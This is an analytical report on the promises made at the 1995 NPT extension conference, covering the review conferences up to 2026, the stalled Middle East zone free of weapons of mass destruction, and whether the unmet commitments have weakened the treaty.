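Russia prevented agreement in 2022, after the 2015 conference had also failed. It objected to references to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, which its forces had occupied. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Tenth NPT Review Conference concludes its work*, the other states were willing to accept the final draft even though it was weak on disarmament. The nuclear-weapon states had already rejected specific commitments with dates, but the draft renewed the old promises, including the undertaking of 2000.

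The preparatory meetings promised in Decision 1 have taken place before every conference, but none has produced agreed recommendations on substance. In 2024 the chair could only issue a personal summary. According to Arms Control Today's *Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (2025), delegates nearly agreed in 2025 on improving the review process itself, but disputes among nuclear-weapon states, including China, ended the effort on the last day.

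Members have therefore agreed on a substantive outcome at two of the six conferences since 1995, in 2000 and 2010, compared with two of the four before 1995. These results show no sign that the stronger process made agreement easier, though the numbers are small and some of the later conferences met in difficult years.

### The 2026 conference

The eleventh review conference met in New York from 27 April to 22 May 2026. American and Israeli forces had attacked Iranian nuclear facilities in June 2025 and again from February 2026. On the first day the United States objected to Iran's election as one of the conference's many vice-presidents.

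Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, the president of the 2026 review conference, circulated a 13-page draft on 6 May, in the second week. Delegates in 2022 had waited until the final week for a comparable text, as Elbahtimy notes in *The Clock Ticks Down* (2026). Viet revised his draft four times. The 17 May version had 93 operative paragraphs, and the next, on 21 May, had 45. He issued an eight-page final draft in the early hours of 22 May.

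Some of the cuts only shortened the document, but others removed commitments, as the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) and several observers recorded.

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final draft |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the 1995 extension | It does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons | Removed |
| Disarmament talks | Stressed urgency | "Constructive dialogue", which could help future arms control discussions |
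| US-Russian limits | Regret over New START and a call to keep to its limits | Removed |
| Production of fissile material for weapons | References to moratoriums | Removed |
| Nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries | Concern, later reduced to a note that discussion continued | Removed |
| Humanitarian consequences | Those of any use of nuclear weapons | Those of nuclear war |
| Reports by nuclear-weapon states | Interactive public sessions at every review conference | Closed session, in the next cycle only |
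| Test ban | Support for ratification | Support for ratification |

Flatoff and Kimball write that the five nuclear-weapon states, though divided on much else, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) gives the same account. Rauf adds that Russia wanted to replace "total elimination" with "ultimate and complete elimination". He also quotes the American closing statement: "This is called the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, not the nuclear disarmament treaty." Most of these writers favour faster disarmament, but the successive drafts support their description of what was removed.

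The large majority of members kept the call to ratify the test ban despite American opposition. Rauf writes that Russia asked for the removal of a separate phrase recognising a norm against testing, and that the phrase was dropped.

The last major dispute was over a sentence in paragraph 15 of the final draft, which stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The United States insisted on naming Iran. Iran objected that no other member was treated this way, and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its safeguarded facilities. Arab states and most non-Western members supported that demand, but the United States and its allies refused it. Paragraph 15 was the only one still in brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on.

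Viet said that no consensus existed and chose not to put the text to the conference, where the United States or Iran would have had to block it in public. The American delegate blamed Iran and said that his own government would have accepted the draft. He then proposed adopting the paragraphs on the review process as a separate decision. Japan supported this, but Russia and China opposed it, and the conference adopted nothing of substance.

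Nobody can know whether the draft would have passed without the Iranian paragraph. Elbahtimy, who was in New York, thought that other unresolved differences could also have defeated it, and that many of the treaty's usual supporters had become indifferent to such a weak text (*The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, 2026). European states, Japan and South Korea were unhappy that Viet had dropped North Korea and the Zaporizhzhia plant from the text to satisfy Russia. But governments had been ready to accept a disappointing text in 2022 and might have accepted another.

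#### Whether the final draft renewed the 1995 promises

The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) described the final draft as reaffirming the commitments of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Rauf, who helped draft the 1995 review decision, compared the last two versions paragraph by paragraph and found that they only "recalled" these commitments. APLN also reports "recalled" for the 2000 undertaking. Rauf and APLN's account is probably more accurate because they were examining the exact wording.

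In a diplomatic text, reaffirming a commitment means making it again, while recalling it only means acknowledging that it was once made. The 2022 NPT Review Conference's *Draft Report of MC I*, a committee text that members failed to adopt, had reaffirmed "the continued validity of all commitments". The 2026 draft was therefore a step back even from that text.

Viet did treat Decision 1 as authoritative. Elbahtimy (2026), in *One Day To Go*, notes that the draft of 21 May based its operative part on paragraph 7 of that decision as well as on the treaty. Members also defended the decision's timetable. The Netherlands and several other governments proposed holding two preparatory meetings instead of three before the next conference. The sponsors presented this as more efficient, but Rauf considered it an attempt to change Decision 1 without admitting it. The proposal failed, and the members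 scheduled three meetings for 2028 to 2030 and a conference for 2031.

### The defence and the reply

The nuclear-weapon states' best argument is that most of them have cut their arsenals since 1995. The United States has reduced its stockpile by about two thirds, Russia has also made very large cuts, and Britain and France have fewer warheads than they did. Since Decision 2 set no target, these governments can reasonably claim that they made the efforts it asked for. Critics answer that much of the reduction removed surplus Cold War weapons, and that all five states are now modernising their arsenals. New missiles and submarines designed to serve for decades are poor evidence of progress towards elimination. China cannot point to such cuts, and instead maintains that the countries with the largest arsenals must disarm first.

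A second argument is that the world has become more dangerous. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025), an American research group, says hopes for disarmament after the Cold War arose from conditions that have since deteriorated. The treaty's preamble gives this argument some support by linking disarmament to the easing of international tension. At the 2026 conference, China said that arms control did not happen in isolation, while Britain and France pointed to Russian aggression and the danger of proliferation.

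The New Agenda Coalition, made up of Brazil, Egypt, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and South Africa, replied that disarmament "should not be conditioned by a security context". Neither Article VI nor Decision 2 contains such a condition. APLN adds that the nuclear-weapon states themselves create much of the insecurity they cite, an argument that is stronger against Russia, which invaded Ukraine, than against Britain. Governments can also negotiate in bad conditions, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they concluded arms treaties while they were enemies. Poor relations therefore explain small cuts better than they explain a refusal even to promise urgent negotiations.

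The nuclear-weapon states can also point out that most of the goals, including reductions, elimination and security assurances, had no deadline. But the goal on fissile material used the word "immediate", and the defence is awkward for governments that refused deadlines in 1995, 2022 and 2026.

### Verdict on each promise

The verdicts below are based on the wording that members accepted in 1995, not on what they hoped it would achieve. "Partly kept" means either that the result was incomplete or that only some governments kept the promise.

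| Promise | Result by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Regular review conferences | Six held, two of them later than planned | Kept, with delays |
| Preparatory meetings that make recommendations | All held; no agreed recommendations on substance | Partly kept |
| Reviews that look back and forward | Agreement on both in 2000, and on future action in 2010 | Partly kept |
| Universal membership | 191 members counted; India, Pakistan and Israel outside, and North Korea has left | Partly kept |
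| Good-faith negotiations on disarmament | US-Russian treaties until 2010; no talks now | Too vague to judge |
| Finished test-ban text by 1996 | Adopted in September 1996 | Kept |
| "Utmost restraint" in testing | Ten Chinese and French tests by July 1996; none acknowledged by the five since | Partly kept |
| Immediate talks on fissile material | Not begun | Unmet |
| Systematic efforts to reduce arsenals | Large cuts by four states, now nearly stopped; growth in China | Partly kept |
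| General and complete disarmament | No negotiations | Too vague to judge |
| More nuclear-weapon-free zones by 2000 | Two new treaties signed by 1996; support from nuclear-weapon states incomplete | Partly kept |
| Consideration of further security assurances | Discussed repeatedly; no global treaty | Kept, but the promise was minimal |
| Safeguards agreements in force and observed | Nearly universal, with serious violations | Partly kept |
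| Full safeguards as a condition of supply | General rule, with an exemption for India | Partly kept |
| Safeguards on former military material | Some American material inspected; no general system | Partly kept |
| Help with peaceful nuclear energy | Continuing assistance, but no agreed target | Too vague to judge |
| Nuclear safety and open export controls | National practice varies | Too vague to judge |

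## Carrying out the Middle East promise, 1995 to 2026

The Middle East resolution called on all members of the treaty to make their "utmost efforts" towards a regional zone free of weapons of mass destruction, but it did not specify a first step. Members did not agree on one until 2010, when they planned a conference for 2012 that never took place. Since 2019 Arab states and Iran have met at the United Nations to discuss a treaty creating the zone. Israel, which outside experts estimate has about 90 nuclear warheads, has not attended.

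### From the resolution to the 2000 text

One part of the resolution, its call for Middle Eastern states outside the treaty to join, worked quickly. The United Arab Emirates joined in 1995, Djibouti in 1996 and Oman in 1997. This left Israel as the only non-member in the region, so any later text about Middle Eastern non-members was in effect about Israel.

The depositary states did very little to establish the zone itself, calling no meeting and appointing nobody to work on it. The regional arms control talks that had begun after the Madrid conference had already stopped. An Israeli extremist assassinated Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin in November 1995, and Benjamin Netanyahu, a critic of the peace process, won the election six months later. Arab governments took their complaint to the NPT's new preparatory meetings. The 1998 meeting ended without agreement, largely because the United States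 resisted Arab proposals for background papers and discussion time on the resolution.

At the 2000 review conference, the United States agreed to a final document naming Israel, although its negotiators had refused to name Israel five years earlier. Adopting the document required the consent of every member present, which gave Egypt the same kind of leverage it had used in 1995. The document noted that every state in the region except Israel had joined the treaty, and it reaffirmed the importance of Israel joining and placing all its nuclear facilities under safeguards.

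The 2000 document also stated that the resolution "remains valid until the goals and objectives are achieved" and called it an essential part of the basis on which members had extended the treaty without a vote in 1995. Arab diplomats have quoted this passage ever since. It supports their position better than anything in the extension decision, although it refers only to an extension *without a vote*.

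The last dispute of the 2000 conference was between the United States and Iraq, over how to describe Iraq's failure to comply with its obligations. It kept the delegates in New York a day longer than planned. In the document they finally adopted, the delegates asked members to report on what they had done to promote the zone, but they named no organiser and set no date. The 2005 conference agreed on nothing of substance, so there was still no organiser or date.

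### The mandate for a conference in 2012

The 2010 review conference produced the first concrete instructions for carrying out the 1995 resolution. Egypt was leading the Non-Aligned Movement at the time, and the Obama administration badly wanted an agreed document after the 2005 conference had failed to produce one. The members regretted that there had been little progress and decided that the United Nations secretary-general and the three depositary states would convene a conference in 2012, "to be attended by all States of the Middle East", with the 1995 resolution as its terms of reference. The conveners would appoint a facilitator to consult the region's governments and would find a host country. The IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons would prepare background papers.

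This mandate was much more specific than the 1995 text, naming the organisers, the year and the subject. However, the members had also promised the attendance of a state that had not taken part in the negotiations. The mandate required any zone to rest on arrangements "freely arrived at" by the states of the region, but it did not specify what the conveners should do if one of those states declined to come. Arab governments read it as an obligation to hold the conference in 2012, while the United States read it as an obligation to try, since the conference required every state in the region to attend.

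Both readings appeared within a day. The American national security adviser, James Jones, criticised the document for singling out Israel and said that the United States would not permit a conference that could endanger Israel's security. Israel called the text "deeply flawed and hypocritical". It said that the conference had no authority over a state outside the treaty and that Israel would not take part in carrying out the decision. Israel also objected that the text named it but not Iran.

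### Laajava and the cancelled conference

The conveners took about seventeen months, until October 2011, to choose Finland as the host and Jaakko Laajava, a senior Finnish foreign ministry official, as facilitator. That left him little more than a year to prepare. By then a revolution had removed Hosni Mubarak, who had proposed the zone in its wider form, and Syria was sliding into civil war. Laajava held more than a hundred consultations in his first seven months and planned a meeting in Helsinki for December 2012.

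Arab governments said they would attend, and Iran announced early in November that it would too, but Israel did not commit. On 23 November, two days after a ceasefire ended a week of fighting in Gaza, the United States announced that the conference could not take place. It cited conditions in the region and a "deep conceptual gap" between states there on security and arms control, and said it would not support a meeting at which any state would face pressure or isolation.

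The other conveners did not fully agree. Russia wanted the conference to meet by April 2013, and Britain hoped for a date during that year. The mandate had made the sponsors jointly responsible, so each could reasonably say that it was not solely to blame for the delay. Iran's late acceptance may have been sincere, but accepting carried little risk if Iran expected Israel to refuse.

In April 2013 the Egyptian delegation walked out of an NPT preparatory meeting in Geneva in protest at the delay. Laajava then tried to get the governments to negotiate directly, and in October he brought Arab, Israeli and Iranian officials together in Glion, Switzerland. Two more rounds followed there and another two in Geneva, the last in June 2014. Israel attended all five rounds, but Iran attended only the first.

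The talks were meant only to settle the agenda, procedure and date of the Helsinki conference, but the participants could not agree on the agenda. Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general, including conventional weapons, terrorism and measures to build confidence between governments. Arab states wanted to keep to weapons of mass destruction, as the 1995 resolution did.

Each side had a serious reason for its position. Israel has fought several conventional wars against larger neighbours, and it regards whatever nuclear capability it has as insurance against another. Under an agenda limited to weapons of mass destruction, it would have had to discuss that capability without discussing the conventional threat. Arab diplomats remembered the regional talks of the early 1990s and feared that a wider agenda would again delay the nuclear question. Participants at a conference could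 have discussed both subjects in parallel, but they would still have had to decide whether progress on one depended on progress on the other.

No sixth round took place. Israel later said the Arab states had broken off the talks. Arab governments complained that the informal meetings had become a substitute for a conference already two years late.

### The 2015 review conference

When the treaty's members met in New York in April 2015, Israel sent an observer for the first time in twenty years. It submitted a paper in favour of the region's states discussing all their security concerns directly and making every decision by consensus.

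The Arab states had lost patience with the conveners. They proposed that the secretary-general alone call a conference within 180 days, which would have ended the role of the United States, Britain and Russia in deciding when the region was ready. On the last evening, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, the president of the review conference, proposed a compromise. Under it, the secretary-general would appoint a representative by July and convene the conference by 1 March 2016. The states of the region would decide by consensus, so Israel could have blocked any decision it opposed.

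The United States, Britain and Canada rejected this text on 22 May. The American delegate, Rose Gottemoeller, objected to what she called an arbitrary deadline and blamed Egypt and other Arab states for insisting on unworkable conditions. Washington's main concern was that the conference could go ahead before the states of the region had agreed on an agenda. Netanyahu thanked the American government for its decision.

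The three governments' objection to this passage blocked the whole final document, including everything the members had negotiated on disarmament. Other governments were unhappy with the disarmament text and might have objected to it, but the three gave the Middle East as their reason. The result was awkward for them, because a consensus rule inside the proposed conference protected Israel from decisions it opposed, and the draft would only have forced Israel to choose whether to attend. But Israel's absence from a conference of "all States of the Middle East" would have hurt it politically, and this was the kind of pressure that Washington had said in 2012 it would not support.

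### Moving the effort to the General Assembly

Review conferences worked by consensus, which gave the Arab states leverage in 2000 and 2010 but allowed three governments to block them in 2015. In 2018 the Arab states took their proposal to the United Nations General Assembly, where they needed only a majority. Australia had done the same with the test ban in 1996. The Assembly adopted the proposal on 22 December by 88 votes to 4, with 75 abstentions. Israel, the United States, Liberia and Micronesia voted against it. Britain abstained, although it had sponsored the 1995 resolution.

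The decision, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints, asked the secretary-general to hold a one-week conference in New York every year until the conference completed a binding treaty. It invited the five nuclear-weapon states and all 24 states of the Middle East, counted here as the 22 members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel. The 1995 resolution again provides the terms of reference, and the decision affirmed the "special responsibility" of the resolution's three sponsors.

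All decisions require consensus among the states of the region. In 2019 the participants applied this rule only to the states present, so they could begin without Israel. Israel could still attend and block decisions. By staying away it gave up that veto, but it also avoided legitimizing a process that it considered an attempt to impose a zone on it. The United States said it would not attend unless every state in the region supported the conference, and that it would regard any result as illegitimate.

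Every state in the region except Israel attended the first session, as did every nuclear-weapon state except the United States. Attendance had hardly changed six years later. UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* reports that the same four nuclear-weapon states and 22 of the 24 regional states attended in November 2025, with Israel and Comoros absent.

| Session | Presidency | Main work |
|---|---|---|
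| November 2019 | Jordan | A political declaration committing participants to pursue a treaty |
| November–December 2021, a year late | Kuwait | First exchange of views on obligations, inspections and institutions |
| November 2022 | Lebanon | Core obligations, entry into force and a glossary |
| November 2023 | Libya | Peaceful uses and nuclear inspections |
| November 2024 | Mauritania | Further debate on the elements of a treaty |
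| November 2025 | Morocco | Security assurances, settling disputes and links with existing zones |

#### What the sessions have drafted

The sessions have produced reports on what a treaty should contain, but no agreed text. Participants broadly agree that the treaty should ban nuclear, chemical and biological weapons throughout the region and give every member the same rights and duties. The nuclear-weapon states would sign protocols promising not to attack members with nuclear weapons or station such weapons in the zone. Existing organisations would carry out most inspections. At the second session, some participants suggested that the treaty should last indefinitely and require at least twelve months' notice of withdrawal, compared with three under the NPT.

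Conference members disagree about how intrusive inspections should be. Some want to require the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access to information and sites than ordinary safeguards do. Others say the protocol is voluntary under the NPT and should stay that way. Members have also argued over whether the planned treaty should deal with economic sanctions, and postponed the question until the drafting stage. In 2022 one participant suggested that the conference might eventually need a timetable for completing a draft.

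The hardest question is how the treaty would take effect. One proposal would require every conference member to ratify it first, along with the NPT and the chemical and biological weapons conventions. This would give Israel a veto over a treaty it had not helped to write, and would oblige Egypt to join conventions it has not joined so far. But if the treaty could take effect without Israel, the Arab states and Iran would accept new restrictions while Israel accepted none, the imbalance Egypt has complained about since it ratified the NPT.

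The 2023 session made the order of events even more difficult for Israel. According to its report, a country must join the NPT as a non-nuclear-weapon state and comply fully with it before becoming a party to the zone treaty. Israel would thus have to disarm before receiving the zone's protection. Robert Einhorn had rejected much the same sequence on behalf of the United States in 1995. The conditions may change if Israel joins the talks, since the reports are, according to their own text, not binding on anyone in later negotiations.

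#### The seventh session

Oman presided over the seventh session, from 16 to 20 November 2026. Its ambassador, Omar Al Kathiri, had chaired a preparatory committee in New York in early September. Although the negotiation was in its eighth year, governments at the committee were still examining how a future treaty could be structured and enforced, according to Tridwip (2026) in *Oman pushes for Middle East free of nuclear weapons*.

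Statements made around the session show that Arab states differ in their approach to Israel. The United Arab Emirates, which has had diplomatic relations with Israel since 2020, promised to work with every state in the region on a treaty that took account of their legitimate security concerns, according to Al-Ittihad's *الإمارات تجدد التزامها بإنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية* (2026). Kuwait, which has no such relations, demanded international control of all Israeli nuclear facilities, as Al-Anba's *الكويت ضرورة إنشاء منطقة خالية من الأسلحة النووية والدمار الشامل* (2026) reports.

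The session's result had not been widely reported by early December. It is very unlikely to have produced a finished treaty, given the state of preparations in September. Earlier sessions ended by adopting a report on the discussions and arranging the next meeting.

### What each government thinks it is owed

The Arab states consider the zone still owed to them in return for an extension that they can no longer undo. Participants in the 2021 session described the 1995 resolution as an integral part of the package that led to the extension. In 2022 they added that the General Assembly's process did not replace the resolution, so that no government could treat attendance in New York as fulfilling it. Egypt continues to press the issue in other forums. In September 2026 the IAEA's general conference adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards on all nuclear facilities in the Middle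 East, as Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports. Such a resolution cannot oblige Israel to admit inspectors.

Israel responds that it took no part in the 1995 bargain and has no obligations under a treaty it has not joined. It accepts a zone in principle, but its conditions include mutual recognition, reliable regional inspections and, as in 1995, peace first. Critics see these conditions as a way to postpone the question forever. The conditions are demanding, but they have been public and fairly consistent since before 1995, and the governments that sponsored the resolution knew them.

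Israel also points to the record of its neighbours. Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all broke their nuclear obligations while members of the NPT, and North Korea is the only comparable case outside the Middle East. Inspectors uncovered Iraq's weapons programme after the 1991 war. Libya admitted to one in December 2003 and gave it up. Syria secretly built a reactor, which Israel bombed in 2007, and the IAEA's governing board found Syria in breach in 2011. The board made the same finding about Iran in 2005 and June 2025. Syria also continued to use chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

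These cases are a strong argument against a zone that relies only on signatures and ordinary safeguards. They support Israel's demand for stricter regional inspections, which some Arab participants in the New York talks also want. They are a weaker argument for refusing to negotiate, because Jordan and the Gulf monarchies did not commit the violations, and Iraq and Libya no longer have nuclear weapons programmes.

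The American position on the zone has changed less between administrations than American policy on the test ban. Washington maintains that it supports the goal, that a zone must come from the states of the region, and that all of them must agree to the talks as well as to the treaty. In 2018 the Trump administration added that NPT reviews could not be the main way of creating one. The principle behind this position is sound, because every existing nuclear-weapon-free zone began with an agreement among the states inside it. But the United States sponsored the 1995 resolution and agreed in 2010 to a conference with a set date. Requiring Israel's consent before talks begin lets one government decide whether the sponsors can keep their promise.

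Iran, then ruled by the Shah, first proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the region jointly with Egypt in 1974. Its present government takes part in the New York sessions and wants Israel to join the NPT without conditions. The Iranian state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran urges international community to compel Israel to join WMD prohibition treaties* (2026) that Iran's United Nations mission had called on other states at the end of November 2026 to compel Israel to join all the treaties that ban weapons of mass destruction. Iran is right that one country in the region has nuclear weapons and no inspections. But it is a poor advocate for this argument because it concealed nuclear facilities from inspectors, and by 2025 it was the only country without nuclear weapons that was producing uranium enriched to 60 per cent, close to weapons grade.

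### The wars with Iran

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and American aircraft bombed three nuclear sites later that month. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when Israel attacked, but inspectors then lost track of it. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency in July. In September Egypt helped arrange an agreement in Cairo to resume inspections, but Iran declared it void in November, after the United Nations had restored sanctions and the IAEA's board had passed another resolution criticising Iran.

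American and Israeli strikes in February 2026 began a longer war. Al Bayan's *البيان الختامي لقمة مجموعة السبع* (2026) reported that by June G7 leaders had called an agreement between the United States and Iran a historic opportunity. But in November Iran's ambassador was still demanding that the United States end the war and lift a blockade, according to Press TV's *Iran tells UN Security Council to stop reversing roles* (2026).

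The fighting has made a zone less likely. Any zone needs an accurate starting inventory of nuclear material, and uncertainty about Iran's uranium makes this much harder to establish. Israel can cite Iran's enrichment as proof that NPT membership is not enough. Iranian officials can reply that two nuclear-armed states bombed their country even though it accepted inspections, while nobody bombed Israel's reactor even though Israel accepted none. Some Iranians have concluded that only a weapon would have protected them, which directly contradicts the case for a zone.

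The wars have also divided the sponsors. In 2026 Russia and China vetoed an American-backed proposal for a panel of experts on sanctions against Iran, and the General Assembly debated the veto on 1 October, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). Russia and the United States failed to convene the planned Middle East conference in 2012, when their relations were much better.

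A more hopeful view is that a settlement with Iran could remove the threat that Israel mentions most often. A lasting agreement with strict inspections would also provide useful experience for a regional system. The suggestion at the 2023 session that a zone treaty should forbid attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities now has an obvious application. But Israel has learned that it can destroy its rivals' facilities, as it did in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. A government that believes it can prevent others from getting the bomb this way has less reason to give up its own in exchange for a treaty.

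### Why there is no zone

The record from 1995 to 2010 and the delay in appointing Laajava suggest that the sponsors did not try hard enough. But Graham later admitted that Washington had wanted to secure Israel's cooperation and had been unable to. His account is believable because he had failed to get Israel to take even a much smaller step before the 1995 conference.

It is not clear that the United States was unable to change Israel's position. It gives Israel about $3.8 billion in military aid a year under an agreement signed in 2016, and has never made such aid conditional on Israel joining the NPT. In practice, it has tolerated Israel's undeclared arsenal since 1969. American governments may well have been right that heavy pressure would fail or harm other interests, but they did not test this. Russia and Britain had much less influence over Israel and could have done little more than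 hold a conference without it.

Israel's refusal to take part is the most direct reason the Middle East zone does not exist. A zone would achieve little without the region's only nuclear-armed state, and Israel neither accepted the Helsinki conference nor attended the sessions in New York. That refusal was predictable in 1995, however, so it does not explain why other governments promised the zone.

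Regional conflict gave every party good reasons for caution, particularly after 2011, but it cannot account for the inactivity of the late 1990s, when Israel had peace treaties with Egypt and Jordan and the war in Syria was years away. Other regions have not always waited for peace either. Latin American governments signed their zone treaty in 1967, while Argentina and Brazil were still rivals. Whether states already held nuclear weapons is a better basis for comparison, because no existing zone treaty has persuaded a member to give up weapons it still held. Argentina and Brazil had none. South Africa had dismantled its arsenal before African governments signed their treaty, and Kazakhstan had returned its Soviet warheads to Russia before Central Asian governments signed theirs.

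American and Israeli officials have put more of the blame on Arab tactics. Egypt's walkout in 2013 achieved nothing, and the attempt in 2015 to exclude the conveners made American agreement less likely. Arab states also repeatedly proposed IAEA resolutions criticising Israel's nuclear capabilities, which gave Israel a reason to distrust any larger meeting. But they withheld the resolution in 2011 and 2012 to help Laajava, and the Helsinki conference still did not take place. They had also waited fifteen years for the sponsors to organise anything. Arab tactics did not create the deadlock, though they may have prevented an agreement on the agenda in 2014 and probably reduced the chance of a compromise in 2015.

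Every attempt stalled at the same point because the promise depended on Israel, which had not made it. After each failure, the members gave themselves more exact instructions. They named Israel in 2000, set a year in 2010, tried to set an exact date in 2015 and provided for yearly meetings in 2018. None of these changes gave Israel a new reason to take part, and a deadline could only put pressure on the organisers. The United States shares the blame, because it sponsored the resolution knowing Israel's conditions and afterwards made little attempt to meet or change them. The rounds at Glion and Geneva came closest to success, since a wider agenda might have given Israel something it wanted. They are also the only negotiations on the zone that Israel has attended since 1995.

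## Measuring what the unmet promises cost the treaty

Governments have complained about the 1995 promises at nearly every NPT meeting since, but the broken promises harm the treaty only when they lead members to leave, refuse inspections, block decisions or build a separate institution. After the 2026 review conference, Izumi Nakamitsu, the United Nations' disarmament chief, called it "simply wrong" for the nuclear-weapon states to assume that others would keep their obligations without progress on disarmament, according to IPS's *Nuclear Nonproliferation Outcomes Stall in Backdrop of Geopolitical Strife* (2026). At least part of that warning can be checked against how members have behaved in the 31 years since 1995.

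### Telling resentment from other motives

A government that blames a broken promise for its policy may be sincere. It may also be complaining with no intention of changing anything, using the promise as a pretext, or doing what it would have done anyway. Four kinds of evidence help distinguish these possibilities.

Several kinds of evidence can help show whether a government acted because of the unmet 1995 promises. The government should have named those promises, and not only the general unfairness of the treaty, at about the time it acted. Because a motive is easy to claim, it also matters whether the government gave anything up by acting. A state that gives up trade or influence to make its point is probably serious, while a state whose refusal also protects a military secret has another reason to refuse. A policy that began before 1995 cannot be a response to promises made that year.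 Finally, similar states without the grievance should have behaved differently. If they behaved the same way, some shared interest is a more likely cause.

The hardest part of measuring the effect of the unmet promises is finding a comparison, because every member received the same promises on the same day, and no group got a permanent treaty without them. The best substitute is to compare states that cared about a promise to different degrees, or that had the same grievance but different interests.

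Libya shows why timing alone is not enough evidence of retaliation. IAEA inspectors later learned that it had decided in July 1995, two months after the indefinite extension, to revive its secret enrichment programme. Libya was also one of the 14 sponsors of the Arab draft on the Middle East. But it had wanted a bomb since the 1970s, and nobody has produced evidence that the New York conference affected its decision. The test works much better on open policies, because a secret programme comes with no public explanation to examine.

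### Egypt's refusals

Egypt has the clearest grievance of any member. It let the extension pass without a vote in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and no such zone exists. Nabil Fahmy attributes Egypt's later refusal to ratify further arms-control agreements to this lack of progress, but the dates fit his explanation for only two of the four main agreements.

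Egypt signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 but never ratified it, and it has refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention since it opened for signature in 1993. Both positions predate the 1995 promises and come from the original complaint about Israel's arsenal, which the Middle East resolution was supposed to address. In 1996, however, Egypt signed the test ban and the treaty creating an African nuclear-weapon-free zone, and it has ratified neither. Egypt signed these two treaties soon after the promises were made and went no further when nothing happened, much as Fahmy describes.

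Egypt has lost little by refusing to join the Chemical Weapons Convention and the test ban. Members of the convention may not sell certain chemicals to Egypt, and Egypt has no vote in the organisation that runs it. Egypt loses even less by staying out of the test ban. Its ratification is one of the 44 that the treaty needs, which gives Egypt something to trade, but eight others are also missing, so the treaty could not enter into force today even if Egypt ratified.

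Other Arab governments with the same complaint made different choices. Of the 14 that sponsored the Arab draft in 1995, 11 have ratified the test ban and 13 have joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Jordan, which also borders Israel, has done both. Even states with little at stake now normally join the test ban. Tonga became the 179th to ratify it in July 2026, according to LiveNews.co.nz's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026). So disappointment over the zone did not by itself keep Arab states out of other agreements.

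Egypt differs from most of them because it leads the campaign for the zone and has few other ways to put pressure on Israel and the United States. Its refusals are best understood as bargaining by a government with a real grievance. A simpler explanation is that Egypt is matching Israel, which has also signed the test ban without ratifying it, and so would have held back even if nobody had promised anything in 1995. The evidence does not rule out this explanation, but Egypt's decision to sign two treaties in 1996 would be harder to explain if it were true.

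The walkout of April 2013 is easier to judge, and it did the treaty very little harm. The Egyptian delegation left in protest five months after the organisers called off the Helsinki conference. It gave the unfulfilled commitments on the Middle East as its reason, so the link is clear. But Egypt missed only the rest of a two-week preparatory meeting and was back the following year, and the other Arab delegations, which had the same complaint, stayed.

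### Refusals of stricter inspection

In 1997, the IAEA's board responded to Iraq's secret weapons programme by approving the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors wider access. More than 140 states have brought one into force, but Egypt, Brazil, Argentina, Syria and Saudi Arabia have not.

Broken promises could do real damage when the nuclear-weapon states want further obligations, because the non-nuclear-weapon states can refuse to accept them. Egypt argues that it should not accept further obligations while Israel accepts none. Brazil took a similar position in its 2008 National Defence Strategy, which ruled out additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states made progress on disarmament.

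Brazil's statement is clear, but Brazil is a poor case for this test. It joined the treaty in 1998, so it was not a party to the 1995 package and gave up nothing to obtain it. It also has ordinary reasons to limit what inspectors see. In 2004 it restricted the IAEA's view of its centrifuges, saying it wanted to protect its technology, and its navy is developing a nuclear-powered submarine. Argentina has taken the same position as Brazil, but the two countries inspect each other through a joint agency, and Argentina has been reluctant to act without Brazil.

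Most of the governments that had fought hardest over the extension accepted the protocol. Indonesia, which had led the campaign for a rolling extension, brought its protocol into force in 1999. South Africa, which had proposed the disarmament principles, did so in 2002, Nigeria in 2007 and Mexico in 2011. All four kept criticising the nuclear-weapon states for failing to disarm. If that failure were enough to make a government refuse inspections, these four would probably have refused.

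Each time Iran started or stopped applying the Additional Protocol, the change coincided with a step in the dispute over its own nuclear programme rather than a failure to carry out the 1995 promises. Iran began applying the protocol voluntarily in 2003 and stopped in 2006, when the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council. It resumed in 2016 under its nuclear agreement with the major powers and stopped again in 2021, after the United States had left that agreement and restored sanctions.

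The promises may also have had a wider, less visible effect. Western governments have wanted the NPT's members to declare the protocol the normal standard for everyone, while non-aligned governments, often citing disarmament, have insisted that it remain voluntary. Most non-aligned states have still accepted the protocol individually, but their insistence has helped the remaining states refuse it without breaking any agreed rule.

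### The prohibition treaty

The most ambitious response to slow disarmament is the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which governments adopted in 2017 by 122 votes to one and which entered into force in 2021. It forbids its members to develop, test, produce, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. By late November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). Together they make up a majority of the world's countries but include none of the nine with nuclear weapons. Democracy Now!'s *100+ Countries Have Signed Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty* (2026) reports that NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Australia, which rely on American nuclear protection, have also stayed out.

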